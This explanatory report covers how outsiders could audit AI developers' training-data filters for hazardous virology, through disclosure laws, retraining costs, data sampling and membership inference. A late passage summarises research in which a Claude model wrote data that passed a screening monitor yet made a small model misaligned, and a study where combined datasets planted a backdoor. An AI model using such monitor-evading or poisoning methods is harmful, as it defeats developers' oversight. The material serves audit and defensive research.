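A reader can check some of these numbers against each other. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. EngGPT2 uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion weights at a time and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3 billion × 2.5 trillion, or 4.5 × 10²² operations. Ciarfaglia and colleagues calculated 5.7 × 10²² from the hours the chips ran. The two figures are close enough to be believable. They would not be if the company had secretly trained on three times as much text, unless it had also understated the chip hours. This check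 only tests the amount of text, not its content.

### Open weights without the data recipe

Publishing a model's weights sounds like the fullest disclosure possible, but the weights alone don't show what the developer removed from the data.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. This requirement comes from the Initiative's separate 2024 definition for AI, which asks for enough information about the data to let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. Confusingly, Mozilla's page prints the Initiative's ten-point software definition beside the finding, and that definition doesn't mention training data.

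The finding fits most of what Wan and colleagues reported. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best known, were all in the bottom half. But IBM's model, which also has open weights, earned the point for describing its data well enough for others to replicate. Either IBM's model wasn't among Mozilla's 16 or Mozilla applied a stricter test.

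Developers can release a model in full, at least with public funding. According to the introduction to Mozilla's survey, a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. An auditor could rerun any filter on that data without asking permission.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues expected this to make developers more open about data. They wrote that penalties would apply from August 2, 2026, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the EU market a month after that date. OpenAI's summary for the model is therefore a fair sample of what a large developer considers sufficient when it could be fined, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from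 it about safety filtering.

The Act requires developers to be ready to show officials more than they must publish. Annex XI requires a developer to keep technical documentation on where the data came from, how the data was cleaned and filtered, how the model was trained and how much computing power was used. Some open-weight models are exempt. The AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't. An official could use it to begin checking the invented developer's filter, though the annex doesn't specifically require error rates.

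Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which took effect on August 2, 2025. By the end of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed all of it and xAI had signed part, while Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not. The code's safety chapter applies to the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training a model to refuse, and screening inputs and outputs. Signatories must describe the safeguards they use in a report to the AI Office. This requirement covers all three of the invented developer's claims, but the code only encourages signatories to consider making their documentation public.

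### What American states require

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging in court, requires developers to state, among other things, whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. The invented developer could comply by writing that it removed some text for safety. The law doesn't cover the training run or safeguards in the product.

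SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind the law. The state trusts developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get powers to verify what developers claim. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. If the invented developer's framework mentions a virology filter in only one sentence, the public will learn little about the filter from it.

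The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A prosecutor could use this against the invented developer if it had never run a filter. The provision would be much less useful if the developer had run a bad filter, because "we removed hazardous virology text" would still be literally true. The prosecutor would have to argue that the statement was misleading, and would need the filter's miss rate to do so.

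New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An incident report might reveal a classifier's failure, but only after it had happened.

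Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording.

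The table shows how much of an information control each law reaches.

| Law | Data filter | Training record | Safeguards in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | General description only | Kinds of source and size bands, nothing on the run | No |
| EU technical documentation | Yes, for officials on request | Yes, for officials on request | Little |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Yes, in a report to officials | In part, in the same report | Yes, in the same report |
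| California AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Description of the datasets only | No |
| California SB 53 | Only if the framework mentions it | No | In general terms, in the framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only if the framework mentions it | No | In general terms, plus incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Possibly, through the audit | Possibly, through the audit | Probably, through the audit |

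The entries for Illinois are uncertain because they depend on what the auditors examine. Transparency Coalition describes the auditors' task as verifying that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols. Such an auditor would check whether the invented developer screens answers as it promised in its framework. If the framework doesn't mention the virology filter, the auditor may have no reason to open the filter's logs.

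States are also still deciding who may audit AI systems. California's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend how to license them, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois developers will need their first audits in 2028, so the people writing these standards have little time to decide whether auditors must examine training data.

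## Why retraining is the reference test and what it costs

An auditor with every log of the invented developer's filter would know that the filter ran, but not how much virology it kept the model from learning. Finding that out requires comparing the model with one trained without the filter, which usually doesn't exist.

The missing one is the comparison model, which the developer would train in the same way as the audited model but without the control. If both models take the same test of virology knowledge, then:

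effect of the filter = score of the comparison model − score of the audited model

Suppose the audited model answers 40% of the questions correctly. That score alone doesn't show how much the filter lowered it. If the comparison model would have answered 48% correctly, the filter lowered the score by 8 percentage points. If the comparison model would also have answered 40% correctly, the filter had no effect on the score.

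Filtering can even have a negative effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another team, one of which was trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. A prompt containing examples of harmful answers worked better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

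Training a second model "in the same way" requires some decisions. Filtering removes text from the training data, and someone has to decide what replaces it. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. An auditor who didn't replace the removed text would measure a slightly different effect. The auditor should also compare the models before refusal training, because two models that both decline to answer get the same score even if their knowledge differs.

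A developer may use an existing model for comparison, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss and o4-mini, but two such models differ in much more than one safety control.

### Why one comparison run may not be enough

Training the same model twice gives two different sets of weights, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. Reusing the seed doesn't solve this when testing a filter, since removing documents usually changes which text the model is trained on at each later step. Some of the gap between the two scores will therefore be due to this randomness rather than to the removal of virology documents.

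Suppose repeated runs of the comparison model typically score 5 points above or below their average. A single run that beats the audited model by 8 points is weak evidence. The average of four runs is typically off by only 5/√4, or 2.5 points, so an 8-point gap would be fairly convincing. Repeating only the comparison run is enough if the client is asking about one released model, whose score is fixed. To show that the filtering method works in general, the developer would have to repeat the filtered run as well.

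Researchers rarely repeat a training run with different random seeds, even for small models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* used one seed per model because of the expense, and acknowledges that this weakens its comparisons between model sizes.

### A study that trained both models

O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instruction-following examples.

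To build the keyword list for their filter, they had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats, and kept 6,178 terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier was meant to identify these harmless documents so they could be kept. Raising its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the share of documents removed from the last phase from 4.96% to 2.02%.

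The team measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The questions were flawed, since always picking the longest answer would get 46% right. Three other language models could also answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. The team dropped those 405, which left 868. In a harder version with 1,076 questions, the model didn't see the options, and the team checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on either version.

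| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keywords only, throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keywords only, then keywords and classifier in the last phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier, throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Keywords and classifier, then keywords only in the last phase | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

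The keyword filter lowered the score by 7.6 points on the multiple-choice version and by 11.9 points with the options hidden. An auditor who had seen only the filtered model's 35.37% on the multiple-choice version might have concluded that the filter had failed, since that score is well above guessing. Comparison with the unfiltered model shows that the filter removed about two fifths of the advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version and all of it with the options hidden.

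Another possible explanation was that the filter had removed so many exam-style texts that the model was worse at multiple choice in general. To test this, the team gave one filtered model and the unfiltered model the same extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap of nearly ten points between them stayed the same.

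The team released only one model for each filter setting, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from run-to-run randomness. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47% and one filtered model scored 54%. There is no obvious reason why removing biology papers would raise that score, so chance may move some scores by several points. The differences among the four filtered models are therefore probably not worth interpreting. But all four scored well below the unfiltered model on both versions of the biology test, which would be unlikely if the filter did nothing.

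The filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of further training on biology was also relative to models with other safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not weaken the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The protein researchers estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in rented chips. Getting suitable text may be the larger obstacle, since the datasets and questions behind these experiments cost more than $200,000 to make.

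However, filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt contained the information they needed. They answered 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers, and they could see the abstract for each question. This result may be more relevant to users of the invented chat app, which has web search, and a developer that reported only how the models scored without the abstracts in the prompt would give those users the wrong idea.

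### The cost of a comparison model

The six-operations rule that gave a rough check on EngGPT2 also gives the price of a comparison model. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. So:

operations = 6 × weights in use × training tokens

For one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, this is 6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion, or 2.3 × 10²² operations. They measured about 3.1 × 10²², mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. Each of their Nvidia H100 chips performed 558 trillion operations a second, so a run took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, the price the protein researchers assumed, a run would cost about $63,000. The contract covering all the team's pretraining runs was worth $476,000.

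Anyone estimating the computation needed to retrain a leading model has to guess the inputs, because developers don't publish them. Suppose the invented developer's model uses 300 billion weights at a time and learned from 20 trillion tokens, a count in the top band on the EU's form. Training it would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. O'Brien and colleagues' chips each did about 400 trillion useful operations a second, after allowing for the repeated calculations. At that rate, the run would take 25 million chip-hours.

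| | Biology-filter study | Invented leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | 6.86 billion | 300 billion |
| Training tokens | 550 billion | 20 trillion |
| Operations by the rule | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 15,632 | 25 million |
| One comparison run at $4 per chip-hour | $63,000 | $100 million |
| Four comparison runs | $250,000 | $400 million |

The $100 million estimate could easily be too low. The hypothetical run would use 50,000 chips for three weeks, which is near the bottom of the range for leading models. A run on 100,000 chips for three months would take 216 million chip-hours and cost about $860 million at the same price. Newer chips do more work per hour and cost more to rent, so the dollar figures are less certain than the number of operations. The developer would also have to do without the chips during the run, and would probably rather train its next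 model on them.

The formula leaves out the costs of data access. A comparison model needs the text that the filter removed. If the developer deleted it, somebody has to collect it again from a web that has since changed. If the developer bought it, the licence may not cover a second use. The auditor may also want to rerun the filter, which can take longer than its share of the computation suggests. O'Brien and colleagues' filter needed little computation, but it occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the time for a training run.

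Staff costs depend less on the size of the model. Ten people working for six months at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $2 million. That is eight times the price of four runs at the scale of the biology study, but half a percent of the price at the scale of the invented model. A university could plausibly find the people and the chips for the smaller test. Almost no one but the developer could run the larger one, so the auditor would depend on the developer's engineers to test their own filter.

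Retraining also creates a safety risk. The comparison model would contain the virology knowledge that the developer tried to keep out of the released model, so it would need better protection than the released model until someone deleted it. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the text their filter had removed, although it was only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

### Smaller copies

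A developer could instead train small models with and without the filter. A copy with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the training tokens takes a hundredth of the computation to train. For the invented model, that is about $1 million per run, or $8 million for four runs with the filter and four without. But it is hard to know whether a result from the small models applies to the large one.

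Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect of a medical filter changes with model size. They labelled tokens as medical or not, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. One version of the filter let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

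At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had the same effect as training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models.

The smallest models can be too weak to show whether a filter works. When Rathi and Radford tried medical exam questions on models below 1.8 billion weights, even the unfiltered ones did too badly for a comparison to be useful. If neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model can pass the exam, the difference between their scores is close to zero however good the filter is.

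The protein researchers had a similar problem. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. One test was to predict how mutations change a protein. Leaving out the viral sequences significantly worsened predictions for viral proteins only at 650 million weights and above, and the drop was almost twice as large at 3 billion. An auditor whose largest copy had 150 million weights would have found no clear effect.

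Extrapolating from small models is risky even when the trend looks smooth. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined a filter with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then compared how many tokens of medical papers this model and a filter-only model each needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

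| Weights | Fine-tuning tokens needed, compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|
| 113 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 20 times |

Extrapolating from the first two results, assuming steady proportional growth, gives about 6 times for the third model. The fourth model isn't strictly comparable because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression for it. The absolute numbers are also small, as even the largest model needed only 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up.

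Researchers don't agree on how resistance to fine-tuning changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover the missing ability, while the protein researchers found that larger models needed a bigger share. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while the protein researchers gave every model the same amount. In the protein study, the cost of recovery rose with size but stayed low, and restoring the 3-billion-weight model cost less than $80 in chip time.

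The studies agree that, before any fine-tuning, filtering has more effect on larger models, so a small copy is more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it. But the invented model is a hundred times larger than the largest model in these studies. A much larger model might also work out missing facts from related ones, as in the tiger example, and none of the studies tests this at the size of a leading model. A small copy gives good evidence that a filter removes the right kind of text, but it can't supply the number to report for the released model.

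A small copy should also go through the later stages of training, because a filter can change how well those stages work. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse medical questions. The model with placeholders refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

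### Retraining only the last stage

If the developer saved a checkpoint before the last stage of training, it can train two versions from there, one with the control and one without. The last stage in O'Brien and colleagues' study was an eleventh of the training, so repeating it would take about 1,400 chip-hours and cost less than $6,000.

Rerunning only the training that follows pretraining is a good test for a control that the developer added in that stage. To measure refusal training, the developer can start from the pretrained model and leave out the refusal examples. Because this takes less compute than pretraining, the developer can also do several runs. Rathi and Radford repeated their refusal training with three random seeds, which they did not do for pretraining.

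Retraining only the last phase is a much weaker test for a filter that ran from the beginning. Both versions would start from a checkpoint trained without the text the filter removed, so the comparison would miss anything the model might have learned from that text earlier. In the biology study, switching between the stricter and the looser filter in the last phase moved the scores by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and on multiple choice the stricter filter gave the higher score. These runs compared two filters with each other, not with an unfiltered run, but they suggest that an auditor who retrained only the last phase could easily mistake noise for an effect.

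The developer could also add the removed text at the end of training and use the result as a comparison model. This worked for proteins, where the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one almost exactly in tests on viral proteins after fine-tuning on the missing sequences. It would probably work less well for language models, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were so resistant to this kind of training. A comparison model that had learned too little from the removed text would make the filter look weaker than it was.

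Developers can also replay a short part of a training run, but this checks whether the record of the run is accurate, not what the control achieved.

### Predicting the effect of deleted data

Some researchers hope to calculate what a model would have been like if it hadn't been trained on certain documents, instead of retraining it to find out. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a method with a mathematical guarantee.

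Imagine a dial for every training document. At 0 the document counts fully, and at 1 the training ignores it. If w stands for the positions of all the dials, then the finished model's score on some test is a function f(w). The score with every document included is f(0). The method estimates the score after a deletion by adding corrections to it:

f(w) = f(0) + effects of single documents + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

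Earlier methods mostly looked at the effect of removing single documents. Adding up those effects can underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar documents. For example, removing one of a hundred similar virology papers changes almost nothing, because the other 99 contain the same facts, but removing all hundred may change a great deal.

There are far too many pairs and triples to calculate one by one, so Gunn's method goes through training many times, each time tracking how the weights would respond if someone turned all the dials slightly in a random direction. It stores the responses and later combines them to estimate how removing any small set of documents would affect any test.

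The number of passes is a serious problem for an auditor. Halving the error takes four times as many. With the constants in Gunn's proof, an error setting of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure would take about 60,000 passes, each at least as expensive as an ordinary training run. Gunn's demonstration used 500. For the invented leading model, 500 passes would cost at least $50 billion, against $100 million for training the comparison model. The method would make sense only for someone who wanted to know the effects of a huge number of different deletions, for example to tell each of a million artists how much their work had influenced the model.

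The guarantee also depends on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, roughly that the corrections shrink quickly as the groups of documents get larger. Gunn checked this on microgpt, a tiny program that learns to produce names. After training it, Gunn predicted how well it would have handled the name "max" if the 18 names containing an "x" had been left out of the training data. Including pairs and triples made the prediction more accurate. But Gunn's limit on the error gets looser as the number of deletions grows, and the keyword filter in the biology study removed about 35 million documents from pretraining. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit loosens for a large model.

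The published method also starts from a model trained on all the data and predicts the effect of removing documents. The hypothetical developer filtered its data before training, so it doesn't have that model. It would need to predict the effect of adding the documents, which Gunn didn't test.

### Models with a switch

The comparison would take almost no compute if a developer could build a model in which a body of knowledge can be turned off. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained such a model, with a billion weights, on about six million Wikipedia articles.

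In certain layers of the model, 500 neurons (small processing units) are always on. For each article, a random-number generator, using the article's title as its starting value, picks 100 more from a pool of 8,000, so any two articles share few of these neurons. The model therefore stores a fact that appears in only one article mostly in that article's 100 neurons, where training on other articles seldom changes it. It stores facts that many articles share in the neurons that are always on.

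To test the switch, Ghosal and colleagues replaced the neurons for one article with those for the most similar article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the first article but kept the facts that article shared with others. They also trained a model without the articles, which most researchers can't afford to do, and the switched model closely matched it. In a second experiment, they switched off the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on part of them. It relearned the rest about as fast as a model that had never seen the books, whereas a model that had been through ordinary unlearning recovered within 10 steps. The design did not measurably harm the model's general abilities.

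The protein study describes a related method, knowledge localisation, in which the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a small group of weights and removes those weights before release. The developer then has two versions of the model, with and without those weights, and could offer the full one to trusted users such as vaccine researchers. An auditor could give both versions the same virology test and compare their scores within hours.

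That difference would still be an estimate of the one from retraining. Ghosal and colleagues have shown that the two agree, but only for models with a billion weights and no post-training. Their method also needs the developer to define the sources before training. To switch off virology, the invented developer would have to label every virology document in advance, much as it does for its filter. The rest of the model would learn from any documents it missed, and would retain a hazardous fact that also appeared in ordinary news articles. Since the developer has to build in the switch from the start, an auditor can't add it to a finished model.

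## Finding out what was in the training data

When nobody can afford a comparison model, an auditor can still try to find out how much hazardous virology the filter left in the training data. If the developer opens its datasets, the auditor can search them directly. Otherwise the auditor has to infer what they contained from the model's behaviour, which is far less reliable.

### Reading a random sample

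Suppose the invented developer's filter discarded 5 million documents and kept 400 million. The auditor reads 10,000 of the kept documents, picked at random, and finds no hazardous virology. The rest could still contain a lot of it. If a share p of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that a sample of n documents contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is reasonably compatible with an empty sample, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

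(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.0003. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.03% of the kept documents are hazardous. But 0.03% of 400 million is about 120,000 documents. (For any empty sample, 3/n gives nearly the same answer.)

A sample of the discarded documents is more informative, because hazardous documents are much more common there. If the auditor reads 1,000 discarded documents and judges 10 to be hazardous, the filter caught roughly 50,000 hazardous documents, or 1% of the 5 million it discarded. The other 990 are false alarms, so the filter probably also discarded almost 5 million harmless documents, about 1.2% of all the harmless ones.

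If the filter caught 50,000 hazardous documents and missed between 0 and 120,000, it caught between 29% and 100% of the total. The developer claims 95%. To confirm that, the auditor would have to show that the filter missed no more than about 2,600, which requires finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 455,000. At a minute per document, that is nearly four years of full-time reading. The sample would probably contain some hazardous documents anyway. If the filter had missed exactly 2,600, about three would turn up, and the auditor would have to read more.

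A language model could read the documents much faster than a person, but mistakes by either would weaken the result. If the reader misses a fifth of the hazardous documents, then finding none in the sample of 10,000 gives an upper bound of 150,000 hazardous documents in the training data, instead of 120,000.

The developer's figure of 95% comes from 2,000 test documents, so the error due to chance is only about one percentage point. The greater risk is that the test documents were unusually easy to recognise. A filter that catches published papers may miss a forum post or a badly scanned thesis, so the auditor also needs an estimate based on the collection itself.

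### Searching for what the filter missed

Randomly sampling the whole collection is inefficient because very few of the documents concern viruses. The auditor can have software pick out the 4 million kept documents most likely to concern virology, then read a random 10,000 of those. If the filter left in 2,500 hazardous documents and 90% of them are among the 4 million, this sample has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one. A sample of the same size from the whole collection has a 6% chance.

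An auditor who searched with the developer's keyword list would find very little, because the filter has already removed the documents that match it. The auditor could instead look for documents similar in meaning to known hazardous papers, or search in languages the list doesn't cover.

A successful search proves that the filter missed something, but doesn't show how many hazardous documents remain outside the 4 million the search picked out. To estimate that, the auditor can add known hazardous documents to a copy of the collection and see how many the search picks out. Suppose it picks out 270 of 300, or 90%, and the auditor then reads 10,000 of the 4 million documents and finds six hazardous ones that the filter missed. That suggests the filter missed 2,400 among the 4 million and about 2,700 in the whole collection.

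Six is a small number, so the true total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 5,800. That range is still far narrower than 0 to 120,000, for the same amount of reading. If the filter did catch 50,000 documents, its catch rate was between 90% and 98%, and the developer's claim looks believable.

This calculation assumes that the planted documents are about as hard to find as the documents the filter actually missed. The auditor should therefore run the developer's filter on the candidate documents first and plant only those that get past it. A kind of document that nobody thought to plant could still escape both the filter and the search.

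### Disagreement about what counts as an error

All these estimates depend on someone deciding which documents are hazardous. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four pretraining filters with human judgement. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and two were classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The team ran these filters, and three classifiers of the kind developers use to screen requests and answers, on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences.

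The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the other classifiers flagged. One filter flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which a student wanted to keep as health information. The list of sexual words was an especially blunt filter. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, it flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender.

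Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not estimate how often these filters are wrong on the web as a whole. The students also applied a different criterion from the filters. They were asked to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so a student could agree that a sentence contained a slur and still want to keep it. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time.

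None of these filters were designed to detect dangerous science, but an auditor of the virology filter would have the same difficulty. To measure the filter's errors, reviewers have to apply the developer's written definition even where they disagree with it. Whether the definition is too broad is a separate question. At least two reviewers should judge each document independently, and the audit should report how often they differed.

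Another classifier can't replace the student reviewers. One screening classifier flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or the way they depicted people, although all four filters had passed them. The students rejected most of what such classifiers flagged, so many of these sentences may not be ones the filters should have caught.

### Checking the later training stages

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so software can check every example and people can read all the suspicious ones. They also need a stricter check, because researchers have undone a model's refusal training with a small number of harmful examples. If a random sample of 10,000 examples from a set of 100,000 contains no hazardous ones, the full set could still contain almost 30, which would hardly matter in pretraining but could matter in fine-tuning.

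*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) gives a small-scale example of a check that an auditor could repeat. Li trained a tiny model on a single chip and published the rules and counts for the data in its second training phase. The process kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 candidate records. One rule, meant to keep out Li's test questions, removed 23 records. It rejected any record that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test question and also matched at least 60% of its wording in order.

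Li describes this check as "not a proof of zero contamination", because it would miss a reworded question. A search for passages from hazardous papers would likewise miss a summary of their methods.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns partly from answers it writes during training, so the auditor has to sample those answers as well as the tasks. For example, the model might earn a reward for a hazardous answer to a request for help with a biology experiment. The developer could not have filtered that answer out of a dataset beforehand, because the model wrote it during training.

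### Data that passes inspection and still causes harm

Some training data looks harmless but makes a model behave badly. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, describe a test at Anthropic in which they told a Claude model to write such data. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data, and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that the model would pursue or encourage things its developers don't want. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

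The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor. Someone who slips text into a web crawl usually can't do that, but a developer's own staff, or an AI system that writes its training data, might well have access to the monitor. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

Datasets that are harmless separately can also be harmful when combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves could create a backdoor once the team added clean, contrasting examples. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The team showed this in small models with purpose-built datasets, so nobody knows how often it happens by accident. If it does happen in practice, a developer that tests each dataset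 separately could approve two that are harmful together.

These findings matter less for the virology filter than for broader safety claims. Both findings concern a model's behaviour, whereas the filter is meant to remove knowledge, and an expert can usually recognise a hazardous protocol by reading it. If the developer claimed instead that its screening keeps the model from becoming misaligned, even a perfect reading of the data wouldn't confirm it.

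Everything so far also assumes that the data the auditor inspected is the data the developer used, which needs separate proof.

### Judging from the model alone

An auditor who can't see the data may try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. For a text of T tokens:

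loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the auditor chooses a threshold and concludes that any text with a loss below it was in the data. If the model gives every token of one paper a probability of 1/2 and every token of another a probability of 1/4, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39. With a threshold of 1, the auditor would conclude that the model had trained on the first paper but not the second.

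But the first paper may be easier to predict. A paper full of stock phrases can have a low loss even in a model that never saw it. Better methods subtract the loss that a reference model gives the same text. The ideal reference is again a comparison model, one that differs only in not having seen that one document.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these methods can't provide convincing evidence of what a commercial model was trained on. Anyone accusing a developer of using a text needs to know the test's false positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result if the text was not in the training data. Measuring it would mean training the model many times without the text and counting the positive results, but an outsider doesn't have the rest of the data or the money to do this.

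Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts that can't have been in the training data, such as news articles published after the developer collected it. But newer articles mention newer events, so they may be harder for a model to predict for that reason alone. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but the stated date may be wrong, and the developer may have copied a particular website long before it.

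Zhang and colleagues also show that a test's low error rate on other texts may not apply to the text in dispute. In their hypothetical example, the model was not trained on the disputed text, and its loss on that text is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on chance in training. Its loss on every other unseen text is 1. A test that flags any text with a loss below 0.5 as training data would never wrongly flag the other texts, but it would wrongly flag the disputed text in half of all training runs.

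An author might instead compare a published book with drafts that nobody else has seen. To show why this fails, Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could just as well have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Similarly, the invented developer's model could easily predict a well-known virology paper because it had trained on news reports about it, even if the filter had removed the paper itself.

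### Evidence that does work

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a text before publishing it. For example, a news site might add a random nine-digit number to each article, chosen from a billion possibilities. The owner then ranks all the possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model was not trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking. So if there are N possibilities and the owner accuses the developer only when the real number is among the k lowest, the false positive rate is at most k/N. For a rate of 1%, the news site's real number has to be among the lowest 10 million.

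One way to find out whether a model was trained on particular text is to check for traces of a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The watermark leaves these traces if the model trains on enough of the text. Another way is to get the model to reproduce a long and unusual passage from a short prompt, which it is very unlikely to do by luck.

Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they don't help with papers already online. Zhang and colleagues aim their argument at outsiders, and consider membership inference sound when researchers control the training data, because the researchers can then measure the false positive rate. A cooperative developer could give an auditor something close to that control by setting aside randomly chosen documents before training.

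### A controlled test on OLMo 2

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the model's training data and recipe. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of its pretraining with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents.

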